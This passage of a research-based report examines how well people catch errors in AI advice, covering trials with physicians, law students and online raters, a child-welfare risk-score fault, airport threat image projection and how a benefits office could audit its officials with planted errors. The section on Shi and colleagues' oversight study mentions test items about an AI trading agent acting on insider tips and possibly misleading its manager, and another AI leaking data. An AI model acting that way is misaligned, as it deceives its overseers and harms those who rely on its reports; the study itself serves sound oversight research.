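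Qazi and colleagues planned a second trial to test warning signals on individual recommendations. The registration, *Mitigating automation bias in physician LLM diagnostic reasoning using behavioral nudges*, again describes six cases, half of them with deliberate errors in the recommendations. One group sees the recommendations in the standard format. The other group first sees how accurate ChatGPT is on standard medical datasets, then sees a coloured confidence signal beside each recommendation, such as red for low confidence.

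What such a trial shows depends on how well the colours match the errors. If all the wrong recommendations are red and all the right ones green, a physician can get a perfect score by rejecting everything red, which only shows that the physician follows the colours as a second adviser. A tester could check for this by planting some errors under green signals, since physicians who simply obey the colours would miss them all.

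Showing people an accuracy figure may not make them more careful either. Participants in the heart-sound experiment also saw one, and Schlicker and colleagues suspect that it made them trust the system too much. A figure based on standard test cases will mislead anyone who trusts it if the system does worse on real cases.

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician who reads a mistaken note from a respected colleague may well make a worse diagnosis too. If so, an experiment in which all the advice comes from an AI system can show that bad advice worsens people's judgments, but not that people trust AI too much.

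The objection seems right about Qazi and colleagues' first trial, since everyone in it had advice from the same chatbot. It also applies to the heart-sound and drug experiments, because no participants were told that the same advice came from a person. Shaw and Nave's participants without a chatbot had no advice, so comparing them with the chatbot users can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of advice either.

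Some evidence also supports the objection. In an earlier study, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (2025), Vinas and colleagues gave the drug task to ordinary internet users without explicitly attributing the labels to an AI system, and those participants made the same mistakes. But they were not physicians, and they may have had their own ideas about where the labels came from, so the comparison is only suggestive.

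To settle the matter, researchers would need a control group that receives the same right and wrong recommendations, word for word, but believes they come from a human colleague, and a third group that works without advice. Suppose physicians get 80% of cases right alone, 60% with wrong advice from a supposed colleague, and 50% with the same wrong advice from a supposed AI system. Wrong information would account for 20 points of the loss, and the belief that it came from an AI system for another 10. If physicians did equally well with wrong advice from either supposed source, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right.

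Changing the name on the advice tests only the effect of what people believe about its source. The way AI systems write may also mislead people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. Researchers could test it by having physicians and a chatbot write recommendations with the same content, then varying the named source independently of the actual one.

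To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 40% to 30%, such an experiment would need about 360 decisions on wrong advice in each group. If each physician sees three errors, that means at least 120 physicians per group, compared with 22 in Qazi and colleagues' first trial.

The answer matters less to a supervisor in a benefits office, because a wrong refusal harms the claimant whether the official accepted the mistake from an AI or a colleague. But it affects the remedy. If people are especially trusting of AI, teaching officials about its weaknesses could help. If they trust everyone equally, the office needs to make it easier to check a claim, whoever recommended the decision.

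### How far the results carry over to work

All of these experiments measure how groups of people respond to bad advice, and most say little about any one person's judgment.

| Experiment | Wrong advice per person | Unaided baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, first trial | 3 recommendations, some never opened | No |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About 2 answers that the person actually saw | Yes, a separate group |
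| Schlicker and colleagues | 20 recommendations | Yes, for half of the participants |
| Vinas and colleagues | One mistake, repeated for 60 patients | No |

Three errors are far too few to judge an individual, though twenty are more informative. The heart-sound experiment suggests that people differ a lot in how often they catch errors. Among participants who answered first, the standard deviation of the catch rate on the last ten recordings was 27 percentage points, more than luck alone would produce.

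The tasks also took away much of what professionals use to catch mistakes. A cardiologist listening to a real patient's heart can take the pulse and ask about breathlessness, whereas participants had a recording and the patient's sex and age group. With the invented disease, physicians had no medical knowledge to draw on. An experienced benefits official, who can recognize an implausible rent for the area, might do better than these participants. Qazi and colleagues' written cases were closer to ordinary work, and their physicians could look things up. But those physicians knew they were in a study, and they had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, more than many officials get.

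About half of the advice was wrong in the puzzle and heart-sound experiments, and for the physicians who received planted errors in Qazi and colleagues' first trial. Few offices would keep a system with that error rate. When advice is wrong that often, checking each recommendation is well worth the effort, so participants who didn't check are harder to defend than an official who doesn't check a system that is wrong 2% of the time. But the defence depends on what people knew about the system, and the researchers had told participants in the heart-sound experiment that it was 96% accurate.

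In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) found that people were less willing to use an AI tool the more errors they saw it make. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five of them wrong. They could then bid for the chance to use it on a new diagram and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. At the success rates participants had seen, the chance was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, ignoring the effort of writing a request. Between one error and five, bids therefore fell by only 6 cents while the value of the chance fell by 20. Whether the tool failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

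A tester who plants many errors may therefore make people more suspicious than they would be at work, and measure too high a catch rate. The effect is probably modest if people adjust as little as Anthis and colleagues' participants did, and there may be no effect if nobody tells them which advice was wrong. Qazi and colleagues and Shaw and Nave used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and people who have since become used to much better systems may check less than those participants did.

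Finally, researchers seldom report how much good advice people reject. Blanchard and colleagues' summary table lists measures from signal detection theory as the outcome for only one of its 18 studies. The data needed to calculate these rejections often exist already. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, the physicians given planted errors had access to 66 wrong and 66 right recommendations. Anyone with a record of which recommendations each physician opened and whether the final diagnosis matched them could calculate the group's catch rate and false rejection rate without recruiting more participants.

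## Studies of mistakes the AI made by itself

Planted errors are limited to mistakes that a tester thought of. Natural errors are more realistic, and researchers can study them without deceiving anyone. The researchers let the adviser do its ordinary work, then look at what people did whenever it was wrong.

Finding out when the adviser was wrong can take a lot of work, though. The researchers also can't choose how many mistakes it makes or how hard they are to spot.

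### What it costs to find the mistakes

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit over a debt, the court can rule for the creditor by default. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant that checks such cases against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and quotes the lines in the court file that support its answer. The researchers had 66 law students review real cases from Los Angeles, some with the assistant and some without. Nobody edited the recommendations, so all the mistakes in them were the assistant's own.

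The researchers couldn't use the court's past decisions as an answer key, because the court had granted all 188 judgments in the sample and they concluded that it should have refused 4% of them outright. They therefore had three trained law students check each case independently and used the majority answer. Each check took about 14 minutes, for a total of more than 130 hours. At the same rate, collecting 100 mistakes from an adviser that is wrong on 2% of cases would take about 3,500 hours. Even with training, the students disagreed fairly often (on about 12% of cases when they assessed the date of the last payment).

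Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but students working alone got slightly more of those questions right. Each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would have caught about half of the mistakes.

The assistant was right between 87% and 98% of the time, depending on the requirement, so in 204 reviews it made about 27 mistakes on its worst requirement and about four on its best. Only 11 of the reviews involved a case with a defect that should have prevented judgment altogether. Students working alone rejected eight of these and students with the assistant rejected nine, so we can learn almost nothing from these reviews about whether the assistant helped.

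### A stable average and fewer corrections

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, dealt with the shortage of mistakes by choosing tasks that are hard for AI models. They rejected several existing tests because models already scored about 96% on them. They settled on 3,957 questions of the kind that come up when people oversee AI systems. Some are about whether a chatbot's message is deceptive, some are about whether a household robot should refuse a task, and others are purely factual.

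The 416 raters, recruited online, worked in one of three ways on each set of questions:

- **Alone.** Raters saw only the question.
- **With a list of answers.** Raters saw up to three possible answers from the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short reason. The researchers shuffled the answers and hid which one the model preferred.
- **With pre-filled steps.** The model Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones and filled in its own answers where it was confident. Raters could change those answers and had to supply any that were missing.

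Three people answered each question in each condition, for a total of 35,613 judgments. The researchers counted the most common of the three answers as the group's answer.

They also had each model answer the questions by itself, so they could calculate people's accuracy separately for the questions the model got wrong and those it got right. A third measure, which they call the *opportunity*, is the share of all questions on which the model is wrong and people are right. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, and people working alone were right on 36.7% of those, so the opportunity was 0.347 × 0.367 = 12.7%.

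| | Right when the model was wrong | Right when the model was right | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Compared with Sonnet* | | | |
| Alone | 36.7% | 76% | 62.5% |
| With a list of answers | 20.6% | 84% | 61.7% |
| *Compared with Gemini* | | | |
| Alone | 36.2% | 78% | 62.5% |
| With pre-filled steps | 21.8% | 89% | 64.5% |

(The middle column is calculated from the shares that Shi and colleagues report.)

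Out of every 1,000 questions, people with the list of answers gave about 56 fewer right answers where Sonnet was wrong and about 48 more where it was right. These changes nearly cancel out, so the last column alone shows almost no difference. The opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%.

The average would be even more misleading if the adviser were more accurate. If an adviser were right 95% of the time and people's accuracy changed by the same amounts, up 7.3 points when it was right and down 16.1 points when it was wrong, overall accuracy would rise by about 6 points, even though people would be correcting far fewer of the adviser's mistakes.

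People working alone also did much worse on the questions Sonnet got wrong than on those it got right, so questions that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. The list of answers lowered people's scores by 16 points on the questions Sonnet got wrong, but most of their wrong answers to those questions would probably have been wrong without the list.

### The right answer on the screen

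When the model's preferred answer was wrong but the list also contained the right one, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on the questions about deception, and 16% on a task about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would have done much better. Raters didn't know which answer the model preferred, which suggests the reasons persuaded them, though they may have found some of the wrong answers convincing even without the reasons.

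In one example, an AI trading agent bought stock after receiving insider tips, then mentioned the tips in a report to its manager. Raters had to say whether the report was deceptive. According to the answer key, it was not, and all three people working alone agreed. Three others had a list giving a reason for each answer, including the argument that the agent used the report to obscure the real basis for the trade. All three chose "deceptive", but they were less confident than the people working alone, so they may have accepted the answer despite doubts.

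The pre-filled steps may have discouraged people from doing their own work. On the questions about different cultures, Gemini supplied answers to 96% of the steps, and in 86.5% of sessions it left nothing for the rater to fill in, so these raters were mostly reviewing the model's reasoning. In another example from the task about chatbot replies, every step pointed towards the reply that the original user had *not* preferred, and all three raters chose it.

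### How far to trust the figures

Shi and colleagues warn that their comparisons are observational, because they collected data for the three conditions in separate studies and have no record of assigning people to them at random. Some groups were also small. On dangerous plans for household robots, accuracy was 89.7% for people alone, 81.2% with the list and 84.9% with the pre-filled steps, but only 11 people answered the robot questions alone, and they may have been unusually careful.

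However, differences in ability don't easily explain the main result. A less able group should do worse whether the model is right or wrong, but the groups with help did worse when the model was wrong and better when it was right, as we would expect of people who follow advice.

The other main caveat is that the models were not scored on the advice that raters saw, but on separate answers. On the factual and cultural questions, which make up almost two-fifths of the total, Sonnet and Gemini could search the web when answering by themselves but not when helping raters. The 20.6% is therefore not a catch rate, since some raters may have seen good advice on a question that Sonnet later got wrong, or the reverse. If people tend to follow whatever advice they see, this mismatch would shrink the difference between the two columns, and the real effect of wrong advice could be larger.

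The answer key can also be wrong. Shi and colleagues examined a case where raters seemed to rely too much on a model's verdict that another AI system was behaving suspiciously. The transcript did contain the data leak the model described, but the key apparently recorded whether the leak had succeeded, not whether the behaviour was suspicious. The share-trading example is also debatable, because the report mentioned the tips but denied any direct use of them.

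### A fault at a child-welfare hotline

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, responded when a software fault showed them wrong risk scores. Researchers could not ethically have shown staff such scores on purpose, because staff who relied on them might have failed to protect children.

When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible abuse or neglect, a staff member decides whether to investigate. In August 2016, the county introduced a tool that scores each case from 1 to 20 based on how likely the children are to be removed from their home or reported again. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, the tool flags the case, and staff need a supervisor's approval *not* to investigate.

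The fault caused some database queries to return zeros instead of the correct figures, so a family with a long history of contact with the authorities could look as if it had none. The county later discovered and disclosed the fault. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen.

| What staff saw | Share of cases investigated |
|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 that should have been higher | Almost 60% |
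| Score of 11–15 in other cases | About 30% |
| Flag, all cases | 66% |
| Flag that should not have been there | 57% |

If staff had followed the scores blindly, they would have investigated the first two groups equally often. Instead, they investigated cases with wrongly low scores about twice as often, and they seem to have been right to do so. After an investigation, more than half of the families with wrongly low scores in this range had a case opened to provide services, compared with 15% of the others.

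Staff were less successful with mistaken flags. They overrode 43% of them, but also about 34% of all flags. If we treat a flag as advice to investigate, these rates give a d′ of only about 0.2. The first two rows give about 0.8 if we treat investigating a low-scoring case as rejecting its score. The comparison is loose, since a score of 13 isn't a specific recommendation, and staff might have been right to investigate some cases that shouldn't have been flagged.

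The same researchers later reanalysed the data in another paper with the main title *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), controlling for the type of allegation, the month and the member of staff. They again found that staff avoided errors of omission when scores were too low. But a mistaken flag seemed to make an investigation more likely than no flag, and the resulting investigations led to services less often than in similar cases, which suggests errors of commission. The evidence is thin because there were only 41 mistaken flags, and the effect on decisions (p = 0.02) did not meet the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01.

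The two findings about flags are compatible, because staff could have overridden mistaken flags slightly more often than correct ones and still have investigated some families they would otherwise have left alone. The supervisor approval requirement may partly explain those extra investigations, since it makes rejecting the tool's advice more work than accepting it.

We should be careful about crediting staff with spotting the fault. It did not affect cases at random, and the families with wrongly low scores may have had more worrying histories than other families with the same score on the screen. If so, someone who never looked at the score would also have investigated them more often. Many of the errors were also small. Among the cases that should have had a flag, only 10% had scores that were off by more than five points. Nobody knows what would have happened in the cases staff did not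 investigate, so the researchers can't say how many children the staff missed.

### Correcting the score or ignoring it

In a later study, staff mostly ignored a risk score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. Some teams had access to a score from 1 to 20, which they were supposed to look at after reaching an initial decision and then take into account.

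When the score matched their own judgment, staff accepted it without criticism. When it didn't, they usually explained it away, for example by saying it put too much weight on a family's past. Some of these explanations were well founded, since the score didn't use any information from the new report. Others were guesses, such as the assumption that parents' criminal records would raise the score, when the tool didn't use those records. Only two decisions changed because of a high score, and the researchers found no significant association between scores and decisions.

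If a fault had made some of these scores wrong, the teams would have "caught" the errors about as often as they would have decided those cases correctly without the tool. That would be evidence of judgment, because they had read and discussed the reports. But it wouldn't show that they could recognise a bad score, and they would also have ignored most of the good ones.

The staff in Allegheny County don't fit this description so well. After they got the tool, they investigated 71% of the cases that deserved a flag, up from 58%, and a smaller share of the cases with low or moderate scores. They used the tool, at least to some extent, and still departed from it more often when it was wrong.

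### Why the hotline staff did better

The staff in Allegheny County had evidence that did not come from the score. They had the details of the call, which the score didn't take into account, and they could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct figures when the tool was reading zeros. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider this access a key reason for the staff's success. The raters in Shi and colleagues' experiment mostly had to judge the same text as the model, so whatever misled the model could easily mislead them too.

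An experiment with radiologists supports this explanation. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while contextual information that the AI lacked did. They also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. That is a mistake when both come from the same image, because an ambiguous shadow can mislead both the radiologist and the AI, which makes their agreement weak evidence that they are right. However, the main result is about overall performance, not how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes.

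Extra information can't be the whole explanation. The law students in Los Angeles had the same court files as their assistant and no experience of such cases, yet they caught most of its mistakes. The students had specific facts to check. If the assistant reported that the last payment was on 4 December, a student could open the cited page and look for the date. A rater who reads that a message "obscures" the reason for a trade can't check that claim by looking it up. Shi and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters relied on AI more appropriately when they saw search results and evidence but not the model's verdict.

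The form of the advice may matter too. Allegheny's tool gave a score without reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the figures behind the score might have exposed the fault, since staff would have seen the zeros. But they think it might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records and led to more missed cases. By contrast, the raters with a list of answers saw a persuasive reason for the wrong answer.

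Many of the hotline staff had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and a child's safety depended on what they decided. The raters were unfamiliar with most of their tasks and earned $15 for about an hour's work. The kinds of error differed too. Anyone who opens a family's record can see that its history is missing, but even a careful reader may miss a misreading of an ambiguous message. An adviser's errors may also become harder to see as it improves.

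These studies can't separate the explanations, because the groups differed in all of these ways at once. A benefits office could test one of them with old claims that its system got wrong and experienced staff have since reworked from scratch. Half of the officials would see the system's recommendation with the original bank statements and payslips, and the other half would see it with only the system's summary of them. Other officials would decide the same claims from the same documents or summary but without the recommendation, because better evidence helps people decide even without advice. If the system had recorded savings of £18,000 as zero, officials with the bank statement could catch the mistake in seconds, while those with only the summary might have no way of knowing.

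## Planting mistakes in everyday work as an audit

The experiments were short, and the studies of natural errors relied on someone finding the errors afterwards. To track how well its officials check AI advice from month to month, an office could instead plant errors in their daily work and record who catches them. A standing procedure of this kind is an *error-seeding audit*. Airports have tested baggage screeners this way for years by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images.

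### Fictional weapons in real luggage

Airport screeners search X-ray images of luggage for bombs, guns and knives, but hardly ever see one. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a weapon presses a button and immediately learns whether the software added it. If so, the screener looks at the bag again without it; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. Screeners also get a message when they miss an added weapon, as Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*.

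Under EU rules, screeners who catch too few fictional weapons need extra training and have to pass a test before they return to screening. Some airports also reward or penalise screeners for their scores.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined whether the scores deserve this much weight. They analysed 1,199,838 planted images that 728 screeners at one European airport saw between July 2015 and June 2019.

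A score is useful for comparing screeners only if it reflects skill more than luck. Buser and colleagues measured this as *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. They repeatedly split each screener's images in half and checked whether screeners who did well on one half also did well on the other. The table shows how many planted images each screener had to see in six months to reach a given reliability.

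| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

About 100 images were enough for a reliability of 0.7 as long as screeners caught fewer than 90% of the weapons on average. In later years they caught more than that, and the scores bunched together near the top, so it took more images to tell screeners apart. Buser and colleagues can't say whether the screeners had become more skilled or had learned to recognize the images.

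A reliability of 0.7 is enough for comparing two groups of screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 for decisions about individuals, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, four out of five screeners had seen too few planted images for a reliability of 0.8.

Buser and colleagues tested whether skill at spotting fictional weapons carries over to real ones by using the airport's covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. (The paper gives the number of tests as 1,184 in some places and 1,194 in others.) Screeners caught 79% of the items. A screener whose planted-image score was one standard deviation higher had 48% higher odds of catching the item according to the results text, or 46% higher according to the accompanying table. Either figure corresponds to an increase in the catch rate from 79% to about 85%.

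So the planted images measure something real, although the difference isn't large. The difficulty of the covert test mattered much more. The odds of catching the item in the most complex tests were about an eighth of those in the simplest. An earlier study cited by Buser and colleagues found a moderate correlation between the two kinds of test in one dataset and none in another.

The scores also overstate the screeners' performance, because they caught a larger share of the fictional weapons than of the real items. Someone who catches 90% of the planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. Even the covert tests are a kind of planted error, and they can't show how screeners would do against an attacker with their own plan.

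The scores leave out false rejections. The airport's software recorded only a total for the bags that screeners rejected when there was no fictional weapon, and many of those bags broke other rules, such as by containing too much liquid. The scores therefore can't show whether a screener presses the button too readily.

### Plants that look like plants

The scores may be too high partly because some planted images are easy to recognise. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 planted images from the airport where they worked. They judged that 24% of the images contained artifacts, or visible signs that software had added the weapon. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe or float at an odd angle above a laptop. In 26% of the images, they found the scene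 unrealistic, as when a gun lies on top of a small purse where anyone would see it. Overall, 34% of the images had at least one of these faults.

When the software put the weapon in a bag, only 8% of the images had a fault, compared with 65% when it put the weapon among loose items in a tray. In a cluttered bag, it is often impossible to see which object lies above another, so a weapon can lie in many positions without looking wrong.

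Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the scores probably overestimate how many real weapons screeners would catch but still work for comparing screeners. They also raise the more worrying possibility that some screeners look for artifacts instead of weapons.

A benefits office could easily make the same mistake. If a tester changes the savings figure in the system's summary but forgets to update the explanation underneath, an official can catch the error just by noticing that the two don't match.

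### How planting changes vigilance

Airports plant weapons both to measure screeners and to make weapons less rare, because people tend to miss things they seldom find, which is called the *prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched simulated baggage for targets. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

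Professionals also miss more targets when the targets are rare. The news report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe had specialists read the same breast scans in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a setting where it was common. In *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, the Association for Psychological Science reports on a game in which players looked for illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

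Reading a benefit claim differs from searching an image, so the effect could be weaker or stronger there. But an official whose AI adviser is wrong on one claim in a hundred is also looking for rare errors, and planting more would make them less rare. The audit would then change the vigilance it is supposed to measure.

It matters how people's vigilance changes. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but there was no reliable change in their ability to tell targets from other things. (Small studies tended to find bigger shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, so the true shift may be smaller than the average suggests.)

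If planting errors simply reverses this shift, officials will reject more advice, both wrong and right. Suppose an adviser is wrong on 20 of 1,000 claims, and an official with a discrimination (d′) of 2 catches 40% of the errors. This official will reject about 1.2% of the correct claims. Once the office starts planting errors, the official becomes more willing to reject claims and catches 60% of the errors. If discrimination is still 2, the official will also reject about 4% of the correct claims. The official now catches 12 of the adviser's own errors instead of 8, but rejects about 40 correct claims instead of 12. This change may be worthwhile if a rejection leads to a closer look at the claim, but not if it leads straight to a wrong decision.

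Experiments with planted targets have had mixed results on whether false alarms rise. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce the prevalence effect, and only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. But in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues' *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), planted targets raised the catch rate without measurably increasing false alarms.

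In Becker and colleagues' experiments, undergraduates searched for a letter T among many Ls. A T appeared on 10% of the ordinary screens, and the researchers mixed in extra screens that always had one. After each extra screen, participants saw where the T was. They then found more of the Ts on the ordinary screens. False alarms were so rare throughout that the researchers couldn't calculate d′, but they suspect that participants had become better at searching.

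Their second experiment shows a limit of the method. Participants looked for either a T or an O, and for some of them all the planted targets were the same letter. These people found more of the planted letter but got no better at finding the other. In a third experiment, which tracked eye movements, participants tended to look first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often.

If the same holds for benefit claims, an office that plants only wrong savings figures will make its officials better at spotting those errors, but they might still approve just as many claims with an undeclared second job. The catch rate would go up, and a supervisor could mistake the increase for better judgment.

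An audit can even lead to too much checking. In an earlier example, a check cost £30 and prevented an average of £16 of harm when the system was wrong on 2% of claims. If the office plants errors in another 2%, officials will see roughly twice as many errors, and a check will seem to prevent £32 of harm, more than it costs. But a planted error does no harm if the office stops it in time, so a check still prevents an average of only £16 of harm.

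The catch rate measured during an audit would probably fall if the audit stopped. An office could estimate the drop by planting errors in the work of some teams and not others, then having people rework a random sample of claims from both groups.

### Errors in scientific papers

Mistakes in AI advice are often mistakes of reasoning, so peer review, in which researchers assess papers for a journal, is a closer comparison than spotting a weapon in a bag. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) put nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three test papers, then sent the three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal.

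On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Two of the three groups received training after the first paper, either face to face or from a self-taught package, but it had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and also concluded that it may slightly help reviewers detect errors.

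The number of errors someone reports can be a poor guide to their judgment, so a catch rate of about 30% among experts may be less alarming than it looks, even though Schroter and colleagues had told the reviewers that the papers were part of a study. Richard Smith, a former editor of the *BMJ*, has described another test in which he put eight errors into a paper and sent it to 300 reviewers, none of whom found more than five. One of those reviewers would have scored three out of eight despite reaching the right verdict. In a 2015 letter to Times Higher Education, the reviewer recalled telling the journal that the paper was unpublishable, listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more.

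Stopping early doesn't explain all the missed errors in Schroter and colleagues' study. The error that reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper pointed it out, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. Reviewers who didn't reject a paper also found fewer errors overall.

Likewise, an official who finds that a claimant's savings are below the limit can reject a wrong refusal without looking for anything else. An audit of AI advice should therefore either plant one error per claim or score the official's decision and the reason for it instead of counting errors.

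### Estimating the errors nobody caught

Planted errors can also help an office estimate how many natural errors its officials missed. Suppose the office plants 50 errors among 1,000 ordinary recommendations. The officials catch 40 of the planted errors, or 80%. They also catch 12 natural errors, which a second person confirms. If they caught 80% of the natural errors too, there were 12 ÷ 0.8 = 15 in total, so they missed about three.

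The general formula is

natural errors in total = natural errors caught ÷ share of planted errors caught.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. They release some marked fish and see what share of them turns up in the next catch.

The estimate assumes that natural errors are as easy to catch as planted ones. If officials catch only 40% of natural errors, there were 12 ÷ 0.4 = 30 of them and 18 got through, six times as many as the office thinks. If natural errors are easier to catch, the office will overestimate how many got through. The airport evidence suggests that planted errors are more often the easy ones, which would make the office's estimate of missed errors too low. If the planted errors are very obvious, officials might catch 98% of them, and the office might conclude that they miss almost nothing.

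Chance also adds uncertainty, because even if officials do catch 80% of natural errors, they could easily catch 12 when there were anywhere from 12 to about 20.

The office can improve the estimate by calculating it separately for each kind of error. Suppose the 50 planted errors included 25 wrong figures, of which officials caught 24, and 25 cases of bad reasoning, of which they caught 16. Suppose also that the 12 natural errors they caught were four wrong figures and eight cases of bad reasoning. The estimate is then 4 ÷ 0.96 + 8 ÷ 0.64, or about 17 natural errors instead of 15. It still leaves out any kind of error that nobody thought to plant and no official has ever noticed.

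To test whether planted errors are as hard to catch as natural ones, the office can have someone rework a random sample of the accepted recommendations from scratch. A sample of 300 should contain about one natural error if only three got through, and five or six if 18 did. Reworking 300 claims is slow, but the office could do it once a year and rely on planted errors in between.

A second reader also catches natural errors directly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases into breast screening did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people read each scan. An office that can have two officials decide every claim independently may not need planted errors to protect claimants, although they would still help measure what each official catches.

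### Designing an audit of AI advice

Some people already recommend planting errors in the output of AI systems. The "mystery shopping" in the ICO's audit toolkit is similar. An interviewee in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* suggests that companies periodically insert errors into AI outputs, track whether reviewers detect them and share the results anonymously. Whether these suggestions work will depend on details that airports have had years to work out.

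The office should first choose which errors to plant, ideally basing them on mistakes its system has made, which it can collect from appeals and reworked claims. If half of those mistakes involve badly scanned documents, half of the planted ones should too. Otherwise, officials who sensibly concentrate their checks on bad scans will score low. In some of the planted errors, the system should fail to flag a problem, such as payslips from a second employer. A second person should confirm that each piece of planted advice is wrong and that the file contains enough evidence to show it.

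The errors should also vary in difficulty, which the office can check by trying them out on a few officials who won't take part in the audit. An error that nearly everyone or nobody catches won't help tell officials apart. But the errors nobody catches may be the audit's most important finding, so the office should keep them. It can leave them out of individual scores and still warn everyone about them.

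The office can hide the errors among normal work in two ways. It can alter the advice on live claims, as airports do when they add a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag. Or it can take old claims whose right answers it knows, change the names and dates, and insert them among the new ones. Some airport systems similarly show a complete prerecorded image of a bag with a weapon inside. Riz à Porta and colleagues point out that staff can check these images for artifacts in advance. But the images work only where screeners can't see that the real bag is a different one. Similarly, an official who tried to phone the claimant in an old case would discover the trick.

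An official who reviews 40 claims a day, with errors planted in 2% of them, will see about four planted errors a week. At that rate, the official will take about six months to reach the 100 that airports need for a reasonably reliable score. An official who reviews only ten claims a day will take nearly two years, by which time the system will probably have changed. An office with that workload should report results for teams rather than individuals.

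To measure false rejections, the office needs cases in which it knows the advice is correct. Counting all rejections of the system's ordinary recommendations wouldn't work, because some of those rejections will be right. For every planted error, the office could include one claim on which a second person has confirmed that the advice is correct, preferably an unusual claim that might tempt a suspicious official to reject it. If the catch rate and the false rejection rate then rise together, officials may only have become more willing to reject advice.

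### Keeping planted errors away from claimants

An airport screener who misses a fictional weapon does no direct harm, because the weapon exists only in the picture. But a benefits official might approve a planted refusal on a real claim, and if the letter went out, a family could lose its income because of an exercise.

The office's software should therefore hold every live claim with a planted error until the official has seen the system's original advice and decided again. The hold should be automatic, so that if something breaks, the claim waits instead of going out with the wrong decision. Even a short wait could be too long for someone facing eviction, so the office should never plant errors in urgent claims.

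The hold will sometimes fail. Suppose the office plants errors in 200 of the 10,000 live claims it handles each year, officials miss 40 of them, and the hold fails once in every 100 misses. A planted error would then reach a claimant every two or three years. Suppose also that the system makes 200 mistakes of its own each year, and that the audit raises the catch rate for these from 60% to 65%. Ten fewer claimants a year would then get a wrong decision. On these assumptions the audit prevents more wrong decisions than it causes, but that doesn't settle whether the office should run it, because someone harmed by a mistake the office planted has a stronger complaint than someone harmed by accident.

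Old claims avoid this problem, since no one is waiting for the result. The office still has to keep them out of its payment system and its statistics. Whichever method it uses, it should mark the planted errors in its log of rejected advice. Otherwise the system's developers might later train it on the log to try to correct mistakes it never made.

### Feedback and trust

Officials should learn about a planted error as soon as they have decided the claim. In Becker and colleagues' fourth experiment, planted targets helped even without feedback, but people did better overall with it. One likely reason is that without feedback they never learned about the roughly 30% of planted targets they had missed.

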